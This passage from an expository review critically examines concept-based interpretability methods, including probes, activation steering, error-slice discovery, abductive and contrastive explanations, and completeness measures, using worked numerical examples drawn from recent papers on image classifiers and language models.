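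*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a representation to be linear. Theodoridis and colleagues trained their two-answer probes on about 800 simulated images per distance, so a poor result could also mean that the probe missed an existing direction. The high scores are harder to dismiss, and the pattern also appears outside images. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, a probe on the language model Qwen3-4B detected faults with 83% accuracy, while the model's yes-or-no answers were biased towards reporting a fault and much less reliable.

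*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct a language model's answers by strengthening information already present in its activations. The test used 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of the 144 (45%). A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases far better: given one of each, it would rank the hazardous one higher about 98% of the time. The paper subtracts the model's detection rate from this figure to get a gap of 53 points. The two figures are different kinds of measure, so the exact size of the gap means little, but the model's answers clearly don't match what the probe can detect in its activations.

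The most successful intervention pushed Qwen's activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. It corrected 19 of the 79 misses and made 4 of the 65 correct detections wrong. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses, while pushing in a random direction corrected 7.

Basu and colleagues also studied Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck. Switching off 20 concepts associated with the relevant hazard corrected 17 of 85 misses, but switching off random concepts corrected 26, so the result is not evidence that the hazard concepts caused a fifth of the misses. Switching off the hazard concepts also undid 25 of 47 correct detections.

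### Three percentages from one experiment

In the invented example, suppose an engineer adds the missing concept to A's activations on the 300 images that contain it. A's errors on those images fall from 90 to 66. A random change of equal size removes 4 errors, so the concept accounts for 20 of the 24 errors removed. Neither RDX nor the replacement test in RSVC gives this number.

| Calculation | Share | What it licenses |
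|---|---|---|
| 60 of the 80 extra errors | 75% | A's extra errors are concentrated on images with the concept |
| 20 of the 80 extra errors | 25% | Supplying the concept closes a quarter of the gap to B |
| 20 of A's 200 errors | 10% | Supplying the concept removes a tenth of A's errors |

The 75% only shows where the errors are. It would be just as high if the concept had no effect and the model failed on images containing it because they happened to be darker than the rest. The engineer can still use it to decide which images to examine and what to test.

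The 25% is a causal claim, but only about this change, made at this layer, on images like these. On the images with the concept, 40 of A's 60 extra errors remain unexplained. They may come from something that accompanies the concept, such as the darkness. Or A may already have the concept but fail to use it, or the engineer may have supplied a poor copy of it. A better intervention might therefore remove more than 20 errors.

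The 10% matters most to someone deciding whether the repair is worth the effort, because A would still make about 180 errors. All three percentages are correct, but "the missing concept explains 75% of the gap" would be a false summary of the experiment.

The drop from 90 errors to 66 is also a net figure. The change could have corrected 30 errors and introduced 6 new ones, as happened on a larger scale with the patients. The engineer should count both, repeat the random change many times to see how much its effect varies, and check whether supplying the concept causes new errors on the other 700 images.

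The gap of 80 has the same problem, because it is A's errors minus B's and doesn't show whether the two models fail on the same images. With these totals, B could fail only on images where A also fails, or the two could never fail on the same image. Here is one possibility in between.

| Images | Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | A's extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the concept (300) | 15 | 75 | 15 | 60 |
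| Without it (700) | 55 | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| All (1,000) | 70 | 130 | 50 | 80 |

A gets 130 images wrong that B gets right, and 75 of them (58%) contain the concept. This is less than 75%, although A's and B's total errors are unchanged. B also gets 50 images wrong that A gets right, and a concept that A lacks is unlikely to explain those. B may have weaknesses of its own, and the net gap subtracts the errors they cause from A's.

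A share of a net gap can exceed 100%. If B had made 130 errors on the images without the concept instead of 90, the overall gap would have been 40, and the 60 extra errors on images with the concept would have been 150% of it. Reporting the images that only A gets wrong and those that only B gets wrong avoids this problem.

### Missing concepts in image generators

A missing concept can itself be the mistake when a model generates images from captions, whereas in a classifier it is a possible cause of some other mistake. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) searched for missing concepts in four image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky.

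They took 10,000 real captioned images and had each generator produce a new image from every caption. They passed the real and generated images through DINOv2 and a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 concepts. For each concept, they compared the average strength in the two sets and converted the difference to a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no difference. They call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

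The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. All four generators failed to draw the white space even when the caption called for it, while only Kandinsky failed to draw a pan. The exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals.

The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82. Version 1.5's scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Bohacek and colleagues think the shared gaps probably come from the training data, and the gaps that aren't shared from how each model was trained or how much it can represent. All four generators learned from the same large collection of web images, which fits this account. But the study also measured all four with the same DINOv2 and autoencoder, so any concept these tools handle badly could look like a shared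 gap.

The main clue to a cause is that concepts that were rare in the real images tended to show larger discrepancies, especially the suppressed ones. Bohacek and colleagues suggest giving rare concepts more weight in training, but the evidence is a correlation. They didn't retrain a generator on more images of bird feeders, for example, to test whether it would then draw them. Rare concepts also give less reliable scores, and the researchers acknowledge that 10,000 images may not capture them fully. Some of the largest mismatches between individual images came from vague or inaccurate captions. It is hardly a failure for a generator to leave a bird feeder out of a garden image if the caption didn't mention one.

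One comparison involved a known difference in training. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on human preferences produced images whose concepts were closer overall to those of real images. That result averages over all concepts, so it doesn't explain why any particular one is missing. Bohacek and colleagues leave the root causes to later work.

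## Can concepts explain why a single model makes its mistakes?

An engineer often has a single model and a set of its mistakes, with no second model for comparison. An explanation can cover one input, such as the misclassified zebra, or a group of inputs that the model seems to get wrong for the same reason.

### Searching for a change that corrects the answer

Abid and colleagues explain one mistake at a time. They call their method conceptual counterfactual explanation, a counterfactual being a change to the case that would have led to a different output. The analyst first collects a bank of concept directions v₁, v₂ and so on, learned from labelled example pictures. For a misclassified photograph x whose right label is y, the method searches for weights w that minimise

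L(y, h(f(x) + Σ wᵢvᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

As in TCAV, f(x) is the layer's activation vector and h is the later layers, which here output class probabilities. L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of y, so it is small when the model gives the correct class, y, a high probability. The other two terms penalise large changes, and the α term leaves most weights at zero. Each weight also has a lower and an upper limit, so that the search can't add or remove an implausible amount of a concept.

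The zebra's scores, 0.43 for field and −0.79 for water, are two such weights. Suppose the model gives "zebra" a probability of 10% and these changes raise it to 70%. The cross-entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.36. With α at 0.1 and β at zero, the penalty is only 0.12, so the search keeps the changes. Suppose half a unit of "grass" would then raise the probability to 72%. That would lower the cross-entropy by 0.03 but add 0.05 to the penalty, so the search would leave grass out.

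A concept the search leaves out may still matter to the mistake. "Grass" and "field", for example, point in similar directions, so once the search has used one, the other adds little. The search also balances the size of the change against how well it corrects the mistake, so a smaller change might also work. And if the photograph lies close to the boundary between two classes, a random step of the same length might correct the mistake too.

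Abid and colleagues also planted spurious correlations in training data and checked whether the method could identify them in the resulting classifiers' mistakes. For example, if every dog in the training photographs stands in snow and the model misclassifies a dog on a sofa, the right explanation is a large positive score for snow. They report that the method could identify the planted correlation from a single misclassified photograph. This is better evidence than the zebra example because the experimenters knew the cause in advance.

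### Grouping mistakes by their concepts

A single photograph can't show which kinds of input a model gets wrong. An error slice is a group of similar inputs on which a model does badly, and several methods search for such groups automatically. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that most of these methods use a second model to describe the groups in words, so the description has no direct connection to what the model being diagnosed computed. Their method, CB-SLICE, instead works on a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and derives its answer from them alone.

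The method takes the validation images that the model gets wrong and first selects the concepts with the most influence on those answers. Let c be the predicted probability that a concept is present and p the model's class probabilities. Let p₀ and p₁ be the class probabilities after someone sets the concept to absent or to present. The concept's score for one image is

T = (1 − c) · D(p₀ ‖ p) + c · D(p₁ ‖ p)

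D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. For each true class, CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

This score weights a concept's influence by the model's uncertainty about it, and doesn't use the true concept labels. Konforti and colleagues give the label predictor only a yes or no for each concept, so confirming a "yes" changes nothing and only the term for changing it to "no" adds to the score. Suppose the model wrongly predicts "medium size" for a small bird, and changing that concept to "no" would shift the class probabilities from 80–20 to 30–70, a divergence of 0.58. The score is 0.23 if the model's confidence in the concept, c, is 0.6, but only 0.006 if c is 0.99, although the error affects the class probabilities equally in both cases.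 This stage could therefore discard a concept that the model gets wrong with high confidence, unless the model is less sure of it on other images.

Next, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by the model's confidence in each selected concept. It uses a Gaussian mixture, which treats each group as a bell-shaped cloud of points. Two extra terms in the training objective favour groups whose membership predicts both the true concept values and the model's predicted values. One group might then contain small birds that the model predicts to be medium-sized, separate from medium-sized birds whose size it predicts correctly.

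CB-SLICE then picks keywords to explain each group. It estimates how much changing the prediction for each concept would alter an image's membership of its group, and the concepts with the largest effect become the keywords. Because the keywords are chosen for their effect on membership, they may not be what caused the group's errors, and in some groups the model predicts every keyword correctly. Finally, CB-SLICE ranks the groups, favoring those whose members receive the same wrong label and lie close together, and penalizing very small groups.

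### How well CB-SLICE finds known weak groups

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each with two groups on which they expected the model to do badly. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land, so a model trained on it can use the background as a spurious cue. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. The researchers coloured 90% of the 1+1 pairs red and included only a tenth of the usual number of 2+2 pairs.

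They compared CB-SLICE with four published methods, Domino, GEORGE, HiBug2 and Spotlight, and with k-means clustering. To measure precision, they matched each known group to the discovered group that fits it best, then calculated the share of the discovered group's ten most typical images that belong to the known group. Purity is the same share for the whole discovered group. These are the averages for bottleneck models whose concept and label stages were trained one after the other.

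| Dataset | Known weak groups | Precision: CB-SLICE | Precision: best other | Purity: CB-SLICE | Purity: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| CelebA (faces) | Blond men, women in heavy make-up | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1+1 not in red, 2+2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

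In the CelebA row, the paper names women in heavy make-up as the weak group, but its accuracy figures divide women by lipstick. The model is less accurate for women without lipstick (68.4%) than for those with it (98.3%).

CB-SLICE does well here, though the comparison favours it. It sorts only misclassified images, while the other methods must also handle correctly classified ones, and Konforti and colleagues think this probably explains its advantage. The published accuracies for Waterbirds give a rough idea of how much this helps. The model misclassifies about 115 of 3,696 validation images. Land birds on water make up about 24% of these errors but only 4% of all the images, and water birds on land make up 20% of the errors and 1% of the images. A random sample of errors would therefore have an average purity of about 0.22, compared with 0.03 for a random sample of all images. CB-SLICE's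 0.70 is far above both, but the comparison would have been more informative if every method had received only errors.

The number of groups also matters, because a method with more groups has more chances to score well when only the best match counts. CB-SLICE divided the Waterbirds errors into ten groups, while Domino used four and GEORGE six. This can't be the whole explanation, since k-means made 14 groups on MNIST-Sum and reached a precision of only 0.05. Purity also favours small groups. A group of ten misclassified land birds on water would have perfect purity even if the other 18 were scattered elsewhere. Konforti and colleagues accept this and argue that small, uniform groups are more useful for debugging.

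The same arithmetic also gives coverage, the share of a model's failures that an explanation accounts for. The two known groups contain about 51 of the 115 Waterbirds errors, or 44%. Most of the other errors are on images of water birds on water, where the model is 92% accurate but there are many more images. An analyst who recovered both known groups perfectly would still be unable to explain more than half of the mistakes.

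### What the keywords add

Domino and similar methods can also find land birds on water, but CB-SLICE identifies which concepts went wrong. For one group of land birds that the model classifies as water birds, the leading keyword is "medium size", which the model predicted wrongly. About 94% of the birds labeled medium-sized in the dataset are water birds, as are nearly all the medium-sized birds with a lake behind them. The model classifies about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone isn't enough to cause the error. Konforti and colleagues conclude that the combination of size and background produces it.

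This account is plausible and would be easy to test in a bottleneck model by correcting "medium size" by hand on every image in the group, leaving the other concepts unchanged, and counting how many labels become right. The paper uses such interventions to rank concepts but does not report how many errors they correct. Until someone makes that count, the size error remains a difference hypothesis for this group.

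The MNIST-Sum results show both faults that Bontempelli and colleagues distinguish, wrong weights and wrong concepts. The model correctly identifies both digits in the rare 2+2 pairs but outputs 5 as their sum. Since the concepts are right, the fault must be in the final step. The model got every 2+2 pair in the validation set wrong, and only 25 of the 3,775 training examples are 2+2 pairs, so a likely cause is too few training examples. In another group of errors, the model misidentifies the right-hand digit of a 3+3 pair as a 2 and outputs 5, the correct sum of the digits it predicted. Training on more 2s and 3s in varied handwriting would be the natural remedy for these errors.

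### Explaining a stand-in for the real model

Concepts are directly linked to the answer only in bottleneck models. In an ordinary network, the activations also carry other information to the output, so the mispredicted concepts may have little to do with the answer.

An engineer with an ordinary classifier could train a bottleneck model on the same data and diagnose that instead. Konforti and colleagues note that using a dedicated model for this kind of analysis has become common, but their accuracy figures show how much the substitute can differ from the original on the images in question.

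| Group | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, trained in sequence | Bottleneck, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Water birds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Of the 44 water birds on land, the ordinary network gets 11 wrong and the sequentially trained bottleneck gets 23 wrong, so the bottleneck makes at least 12 mistakes that the ordinary network doesn't. As a stand-in for the ordinary network, the bottleneck may still point to a weakness in the data that affects both models, but explaining one of its errors doesn't explain the ordinary network's errors.

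The method also requires concept labels for every image, and these must include whatever causes the failures. For Waterbirds, the labels covered 112 properties of the birds and four kinds of background. Konforti and colleagues expect the results to get worse when labels are missing or wrong.

### Sets of concepts that keep or change an answer

A method that works on ordinary networks has to intervene on their activations. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts from these activations, and look for combinations of concepts as well as single ones. They define two kinds of explanation for an image that the model assigns to class k.

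- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is sufficient for the answer. As long as these concepts remain, the model outputs k, whichever of the others the analyst erases. The set is also minimal, so no smaller set within it is sufficient.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the answer. The analyst erases these concepts and keeps all the others, and the model no longer outputs k.

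Suppose the concept vocabulary for the misclassified zebra is water, mud and stripes, and the model outputs "crocodile" whenever water or mud remains. There are two abductive explanations, {water} and {mud}, since either is sufficient by itself. The only contrastive explanation is {water, mud}, because both must be removed to change the output. An analyst who erased one concept at a time would see no change from removing either water or mud, and might conclude that neither matters.

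In this example, the contrastive set shares a concept with each abductive set. This holds in general, because an answer can't change while a set of concepts sufficient for it stays the same. Canizales and colleagues use this property in one of their search algorithms to find both kinds of explanation together.

They applied the method to five image classifiers and two datasets, one of animals and vehicles and one of satellite pictures. For a correctly classified ship, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to keep the answer, while erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed it. A concept's strength can be positive or negative. "Countryside" had a negative strength in this image, meaning that the activations pointed away from it, so erasing it moved them back to neutral.

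A single image often has hundreds of explanations, so Canizales and colleagues count how many images in a group share each one. They did this for trucks that a ResNet18 had misclassified. Erasing the concept "taxi" changed the model's answer for 55% of these trucks, "van" for 65% and "civic", evidently the car model, for 75%. These percentages can't be added, because the same truck can count towards more than one. They also don't measure how often erasing a concept corrects the mistake, because a contrastive explanation requires only that the answer change. A truck that goes from "car" to "plane" counts as well.

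It is also unclear how much an engineer can learn from such an explanation. If the model labels a truck as a car, its activations presumably resemble those of cars, and "taxi" and "van" nearly restate this. The most common sets were more suggestive for a group of deer that another network labelled as cars. Erasing "traffic" or "parking" changed the answer for every image in the group, which might mean that these deer were standing on roads. But erasing "van" or "bus" also changed every answer, and a deer photographed beside a bus seems less likely. Looking at the pictures, or editing them to put the deer in a meadow, would help to determine whether the background caused the mistakes.

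### What the guarantee covers

Canizales and colleagues build on research in which explanations of this kind come with a proof that the set is sufficient and minimal. Their version has a similar guarantee for an individual image, but that guarantee depends on an assumption about the network, how the analyst erases concepts, and the vocabulary.

The definition of sufficiency covers every combination of the concepts outside the set, and a vocabulary of 300 concepts gives far too many combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues instead erase everything outside the set at once and run the later layers a single time. This one run is enough if restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original answer, an assumption they call monotonicity.

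The quick check can fail when the model has made a mistake. Suppose the model outputs "crocodile" for a picture of a zebra when only the water remains. Restoring the stripes gives the model back its best evidence for a zebra, so its answer might change. If it does, {Water} passed the quick check without being sufficient.

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by taking common abductive explanations and restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another. The model kept its original answer in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the model and the group of images. The rate was lowest for rivers that a network had misclassified as cropland, followed by the misclassified trucks at 65%, and highest for lakes misclassified as pasture. The researchers consider these results good enough to support the method in a probabilistic sense, but "sufficient" seems too strong for the rivers,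 where the set of concepts kept the answer in only about half of the checks.

A proof in the paper shows that the quick check identifies contrastive explanations correctly even without the assumption. However, the proof covers the definition, not the search algorithms, some of which shrink a set by removing one concept at a time. If the assumption fails, such a search can stop at three concepts that do change the answer, even though one of them would have been enough.

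Erasing a concept can leave most of its signal in the classifier's activations. The concept directions come from CLIP, because its text encoder can produce a direction for any word. The analyst translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's space with a linear map, erases the concept there, and translates the result back with a second map. Canizales and colleagues checked this on images with wheels, using a linear probe on the classifier's own activations. The probe's score for wheels was 0.92 before erasure, 0.79 after they erased "wheels", and 0.84 after they erased "ears", which these images didn't show. So most of the wheel signal survived, and erasing an irrelevant concept caused a drop more than half as large.

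The paper's check requires only that the score fall, so, as with the zebra, a changed answer is weaker evidence about pictures than about activations. The explanations also depend on the erasure method. Canizales and colleagues compared three methods. For correctly classified cars, the most common explanations with one method were a negative "flight" and a positive "taxi". With another, they were "civic" and the combination of "wheel" with a negative "barrier".

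The vocabulary also limits the guarantee. Canizales and colleagues started with about 13,000 words common in image captions and reduced them to between 150 and 300 per model. A cause that isn't among these words can't appear in any explanation, and every test leaves in place whatever the activations contain beyond the vocabulary. For some images, erasing the entire vocabulary didn't change the model's answer, and the researchers excluded these images before computing their results. Their finding that ten or fewer explanations usually cover all the images in a group therefore applies only to images that the vocabulary could explain.

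Some common explanations contain words that make no sense for the picture, such as "sausage" for a ship or "rat" for a lake that a model mistook for a forest. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as a possible sign that the model relies on spurious cues. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which concepts were relevant, and the network VGG19 scored worst. But the translation to CLIP's space also worked worst for VGG19, and they acknowledge that this may explain the result. An odd word could therefore come from a fault in the classifier or in the tool, and the explanation doesn't show which.

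### From a diagnosis to a repair

If a diagnosis is right, acting on it should reduce the errors. In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, Chai, Qi and colleagues tried this with a classifier for 12 kinds of indoor scene. They showed crowd workers heatmaps for 240 images and asked them to name two concepts per image, one that seemed to have misled the model and one it should have used. In their example, the model labels an art studio a museum because of a leather bag, and the worker suggests a camera as a better clue.

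An image generator then produced pictures from prompts such as an art studio containing a camera. The researchers ranked highest the pictures that looked unlike the misleading concepts and for which the model's predictions were uncertain. After they added the best 1,500 to the training set and retrained the model, accuracy rose from 86.75% to 89.92%, which eliminated about 24% of the errors.

It is harder to say whether the diagnosis was responsible. Chai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to list typical concepts for each scene, without looking at the model's mistakes. Pictures made from that list gave 87.42%, which they take as evidence that human input is needed. However, the description of the GPT-4 condition doesn't mention the ranking step. Without ranking, 1,500 pictures based on the workers' concepts gave 86.44% in one of the paper's tables and 87.58% in another. Depending on the table,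 the workers' concepts alone did slightly worse than GPT-4's or about as well.

Much of the gain therefore seems to depend on the ranking, which also favours images that the model finds difficult. Choosing extra images by the model's uncertainty alone, without concepts, gave an accuracy of 88.08%. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, and with randomly chosen extra images, accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 86.9% depending on how many were added. A difference of one or two points is therefore hard to interpret.

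Chai and colleagues report accuracy over the whole test, but not whether retraining fixed the errors that the workers had diagnosed. To show that the bag was the problem, they would need to count how many studios with bags the model mislabelled before and after retraining. They would also need to train a control model on the same number of generated studios, with concepts chosen by someone who hadn't seen the heatmaps and the same ranking for both. The experiment shows that a pipeline containing a concept diagnosis can improve a classifier, but not how much the diagnosis contributed.

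### Finding faults that nobody suspected

A tool can recover a fault that experimenters planted, confirm a suspicion that someone already had, or discover a fault that nobody had thought of, and each use calls for different evidence. Most of the successes so far are of the first kind. In the snow test and the weak groups in Waterbirds and MNIST-Sum, the experimenters knew the cause and the vocabulary had a name for it. CB-SLICE had "lake", "ocean" and "red" among its concepts from the start.

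Confirming a suspected cause of a mistake is easier than discovering an unknown one, because a person supplies the concept. For example, a classifier might have learned to recognise one hospital's X-rays by a slight blur, but nobody will collect pictures of blur to test for this unless they already suspect it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a spurious cue to someone who didn't know what it was. They added artificial cues to training images so that the models verifiably relied on them, then examined heatmaps, concept activation methods and methods that rank training examples by their influence on a prediction. None was effective when the cue was unknown, and the problem was worst for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also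 gave false alarms, pointing to a spurious cue in models that didn't use it.

That study used image classifiers of its time, but the difficulty with concept activation doesn't depend on the model's age. Larger concept vocabularies, such as those CLIP makes possible, reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a list of common caption words still includes few that describe properties of scanners and cameras.

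Methods that group errors don't require someone to suspect a cause first, but a person still has to work out what the members of a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) studied this step by showing 15 people 40 groups of images from two such methods and asking them where an object detector did badly. The groups gave some benefit over a naive baseline, but people had trouble forming correct hypotheses from them. Even when a group looks coherent and contains many errors, a person can describe it incorrectly.

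Named keywords should help with this step, which is one attraction of CB-SLICE. Among the groups that matched no known weakness, Konforti and colleagues present the 3+3 pairs as a previously unknown failure. This finding is closer to discovery than anything in the tests with planted faults, since nobody had built the confusion into the data. However, they assess these groups only by looking at examples, because they have no list of true unknown faults to compare them with.

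The fault is also small. The model got between 12 and 17 of the 250 pairs of 3s wrong, depending on how it was trained. And since the method already requires labels for every digit, an engineer could have found the confusion by counting how often the model reads a 3 as a 2. A comparison with that count would show what the grouping adds. It might add more for combinations, such as size together with background, which are too numerous to check one by one.

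The 2026 papers don't repeat the earlier tests with people. Konforti and colleagues measure agreement with known groups, and Canizales and colleagues measure whether explanations recur across images, how many images they cover and how long they take to compute. Chai and colleagues did recruit 20 workers, but asked them to rate how well lists of concepts described the scenes. Their average rating for relevance rose from 3.06 to 3.52 out of 5 after the new pictures were added. This shows that people saw an improvement in the training data, but the evaluation didn't test whether anyone noticed a fault they hadn't expected.

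A test of whether concept explanations help engineers discover a model's faults would give them several models without saying what was wrong. Some models would have no planted fault, so that false alarms count against the tool. Some engineers would use concept explanations, while others would have the same amount of time but only the misclassified images. Each would write down which inputs the model fails on and why, then collect new images to check. Some of the planted causes should be missing from the tool's concept vocabulary, because it may not include the cause of a real failure.

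## How much of a model's output can a set of concepts account for?

A list of important concepts can leave out most of what determines a classifier's answers. "Water" and "stripes" may both matter to the zebra and crocodile scores while a dozen unlisted properties matter just as much. To find out how much is missing, an analyst can discard everything in the activations except the listed concepts and measure how well the model still classifies. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) bases a completeness score on this idea.

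### The completeness score

The calculation starts with a set of concept directions at one layer. For each part of an input, such as a patch of a photograph, it takes the dot product of the activations with every direction and sets small values to zero. After rescaling, these numbers are the concept scores. A small trained network with 500 hidden units converts the concept scores back into activations, and the model's own later layers compute an answer from them. Write a for the accuracy of this concept-only version, m for the accuracy of the full model and r for the accuracy of random guessing. Then

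completeness = (a − r) / (m − r)

If the model is 90% accurate, guessing gives 10%, and the concept-only version reaches 82%, the score is (82 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.9. A score of 0 means the concept-only version is no more accurate than guessing, and a score of 1 means it is as accurate as the model using its full activations.

The score describes the whole set because concepts that are useless separately can be sufficient together. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of independent features is present. Knowing all but one of the features doesn't help predict the answer, so the score stays at 0 until the set includes every feature, when it rises to 1. They divide the credit using Shapley values, which average how much a concept raises the score over all possible orders of adding the concepts. With two features, each gets 0.5.

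For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Since guessing gives 50%, the concept-only version must have been about 88.8% accurate. Yeh and colleagues also appended five phrases typical of one concept to every test review. The average prediction fell from 0.52 to 0.10 with the most negative concept and rose to 0.68 with the most positive one. This changes the text itself, so it is good evidence that such wording affects the output, though a phrase like "wasting my time" would presumably lower the prediction of any decent review classifier.

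### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Yeh and colleagues want to know how well the concepts recover the model's predictions, but their formula counts correct answers. It compares both the concept-only version and the model with the true labels, but doesn't compare their predictions with each other. Suppose both are 90% accurate on 1,000 images, as follows.

| | Concept-only version right | Concept-only version wrong |
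|---|---|---|
| Model right | 800 | 100 |
| Model wrong | 100 | 0 |

The completeness score is 1.0, but the concept-only version reproduces none of the model's 100 mistakes, so these concepts could at best explain the model's successes.

The film reviews leave the same uncertainty. The model got about 1,250 of the 12,500 test reviews wrong, and the concept-only version got about 1,400 wrong. Depending on how much those errors overlap, the two could give the same answer on anywhere from 79% to 99% of the reviews, with the same score of 0.97.

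The training objective adds to the problem because it rewards the small network for giving the true label a high probability, even on inputs the model gets wrong. A concept-only version can therefore be more accurate than the model and score above 1.

The three invented photographs from the first section show how a mistake can disappear. Two concepts, stripes and water, rebuilt each neuron's activation to within 0.2. Suppose the final layer multiplies a photograph's three activations by 0.5, −2 and 1.5, adds the results and subtracts 1.3. A positive total means "crocodile" and a negative one means "zebra".

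| Photograph | Result from the activations | Result from the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grassland | −4.3 | −4.3 |
| Crocodile in a river | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Zebra in a river | 0.3 (wrong) | −0.3 (right) |

The concepts reproduce both correct answers exactly but not the mistake, which came from the small remainder that the factorisation dropped. Dropping the remainder is most likely to change the answer for photographs near the boundary between two classes, where a small change is enough.

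### Measuring agreement with the model

Other measures use the model's output in place of the true label. The measure introduced with ICE, a method based on non-negative matrix factorisation, is the share of images on which the concept-only version and the model choose the same class. In the example with 1,000 images, this share is 80%.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the outputs as numbers, using the root-mean-square difference. Their fidelity error is the difference between the model's output and the output computed from the rebuilt activations. Their completeness error is the smallest difference that any function of the concept amounts could achieve, however complicated. They prove that

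completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where the reconstruction error is the distance between the real and the rebuilt activations, and L is the most by which the later layers can magnify a change. For the zebra in the river, the reconstruction error is 0.245 and L is 2.55, so dropping the remainder could move the result by at most 0.62. It moved it by 0.6.

In real networks, the error is usually further below the limit. Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of extracting 5, 25 or 50 concepts from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. They also trained new functions to predict the model's output from the concept amounts, which reduced the error by at most 9%. The concepts therefore seem to lack the missing information, so a better way of combining them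 would recover little of it.

Agreement over a whole test set can also hide failures. If a model is 90% accurate, a concept-only version that labelled every image correctly would agree with it on 90% of the images but reproduce none of its mistakes. The concept-only version is guaranteed to reproduce some of the mistakes only if its agreement with the model is higher than the model's accuracy. For example, if the model makes 100 mistakes and the two versions disagree on 30 images, the concept-only version must reproduce at least 70 of the mistakes.

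Reporting agreement on the misclassified images separately would be simpler. Kůr and colleagues' inequalities would permit this because they hold for any distribution of inputs, but the tests used ordinary ImageNet validation images. The researchers also say their guarantees do not establish whether people can understand the concepts.

### Concepts with several dimensions

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) represents each concept as a subspace spanned by several directions, which loses less information than using a single direction. Whatever lies outside all the concepts' subspaces goes into a residual. When only a linear layer follows, a class score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the residual.

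This sum would come out right even if the concepts were useless, because the residual would make up the difference. The share that the concepts account for without the residual is more informative. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) reports a completeness of 0.66 for one class in an example of its method, HU-MCD, calculated from the final layer's weights and not from accuracy. The concepts therefore did not represent about a third of what the final layer uses for that class.

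HU-MCD adopts this accounting from MCD. It achieves higher completeness than ACE, an older method that clusters image segments and doesn't track how much information it discards. Grobrügge and colleagues claim that HU-MCD finds more understandable concepts than MCD with the same attention to completeness, but they don't claim a higher completeness score. HU-MCD uses a segmentation model to cut photographs into objects and parts before looking for concepts, whereas MCD works with the blocky grid of positions inside the network.

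In a user study, 41 people matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five groups of examples, each representing a concept. They chose correctly 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. They also rated 67% of HU-MCD's concepts as recognisable, against 46% for ACE and 50% for MCD. One concept for the class "tailed frog" consisted of human hands, which may be a spurious cue, and nobody had to suggest it beforehand.

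To test the importance scores, the researchers masked the concepts in an image one at a time, starting with the most important. Accuracy should fall quickly if the order is right, and it fell faster with HU-MCD than with the other two methods. When they instead revealed the concepts one at a time, HU-MCD again did at least as well as MCD.

### When the surrogate does the work

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), Kumar and Ahuja argued that neither deletion tests like this one nor existing completeness measures show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes.

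They object to deletion because nobody knows how to remove a concept cleanly. Setting it to zero or painting over its pixels may leave part of it in place or damage other concepts. When Canizales and colleagues erased "wheels", most of the wheel signal remained in the activations. Deletion can also produce activations unlike those of any real image, and a network's output for such activations may have little to do with how it normally works.

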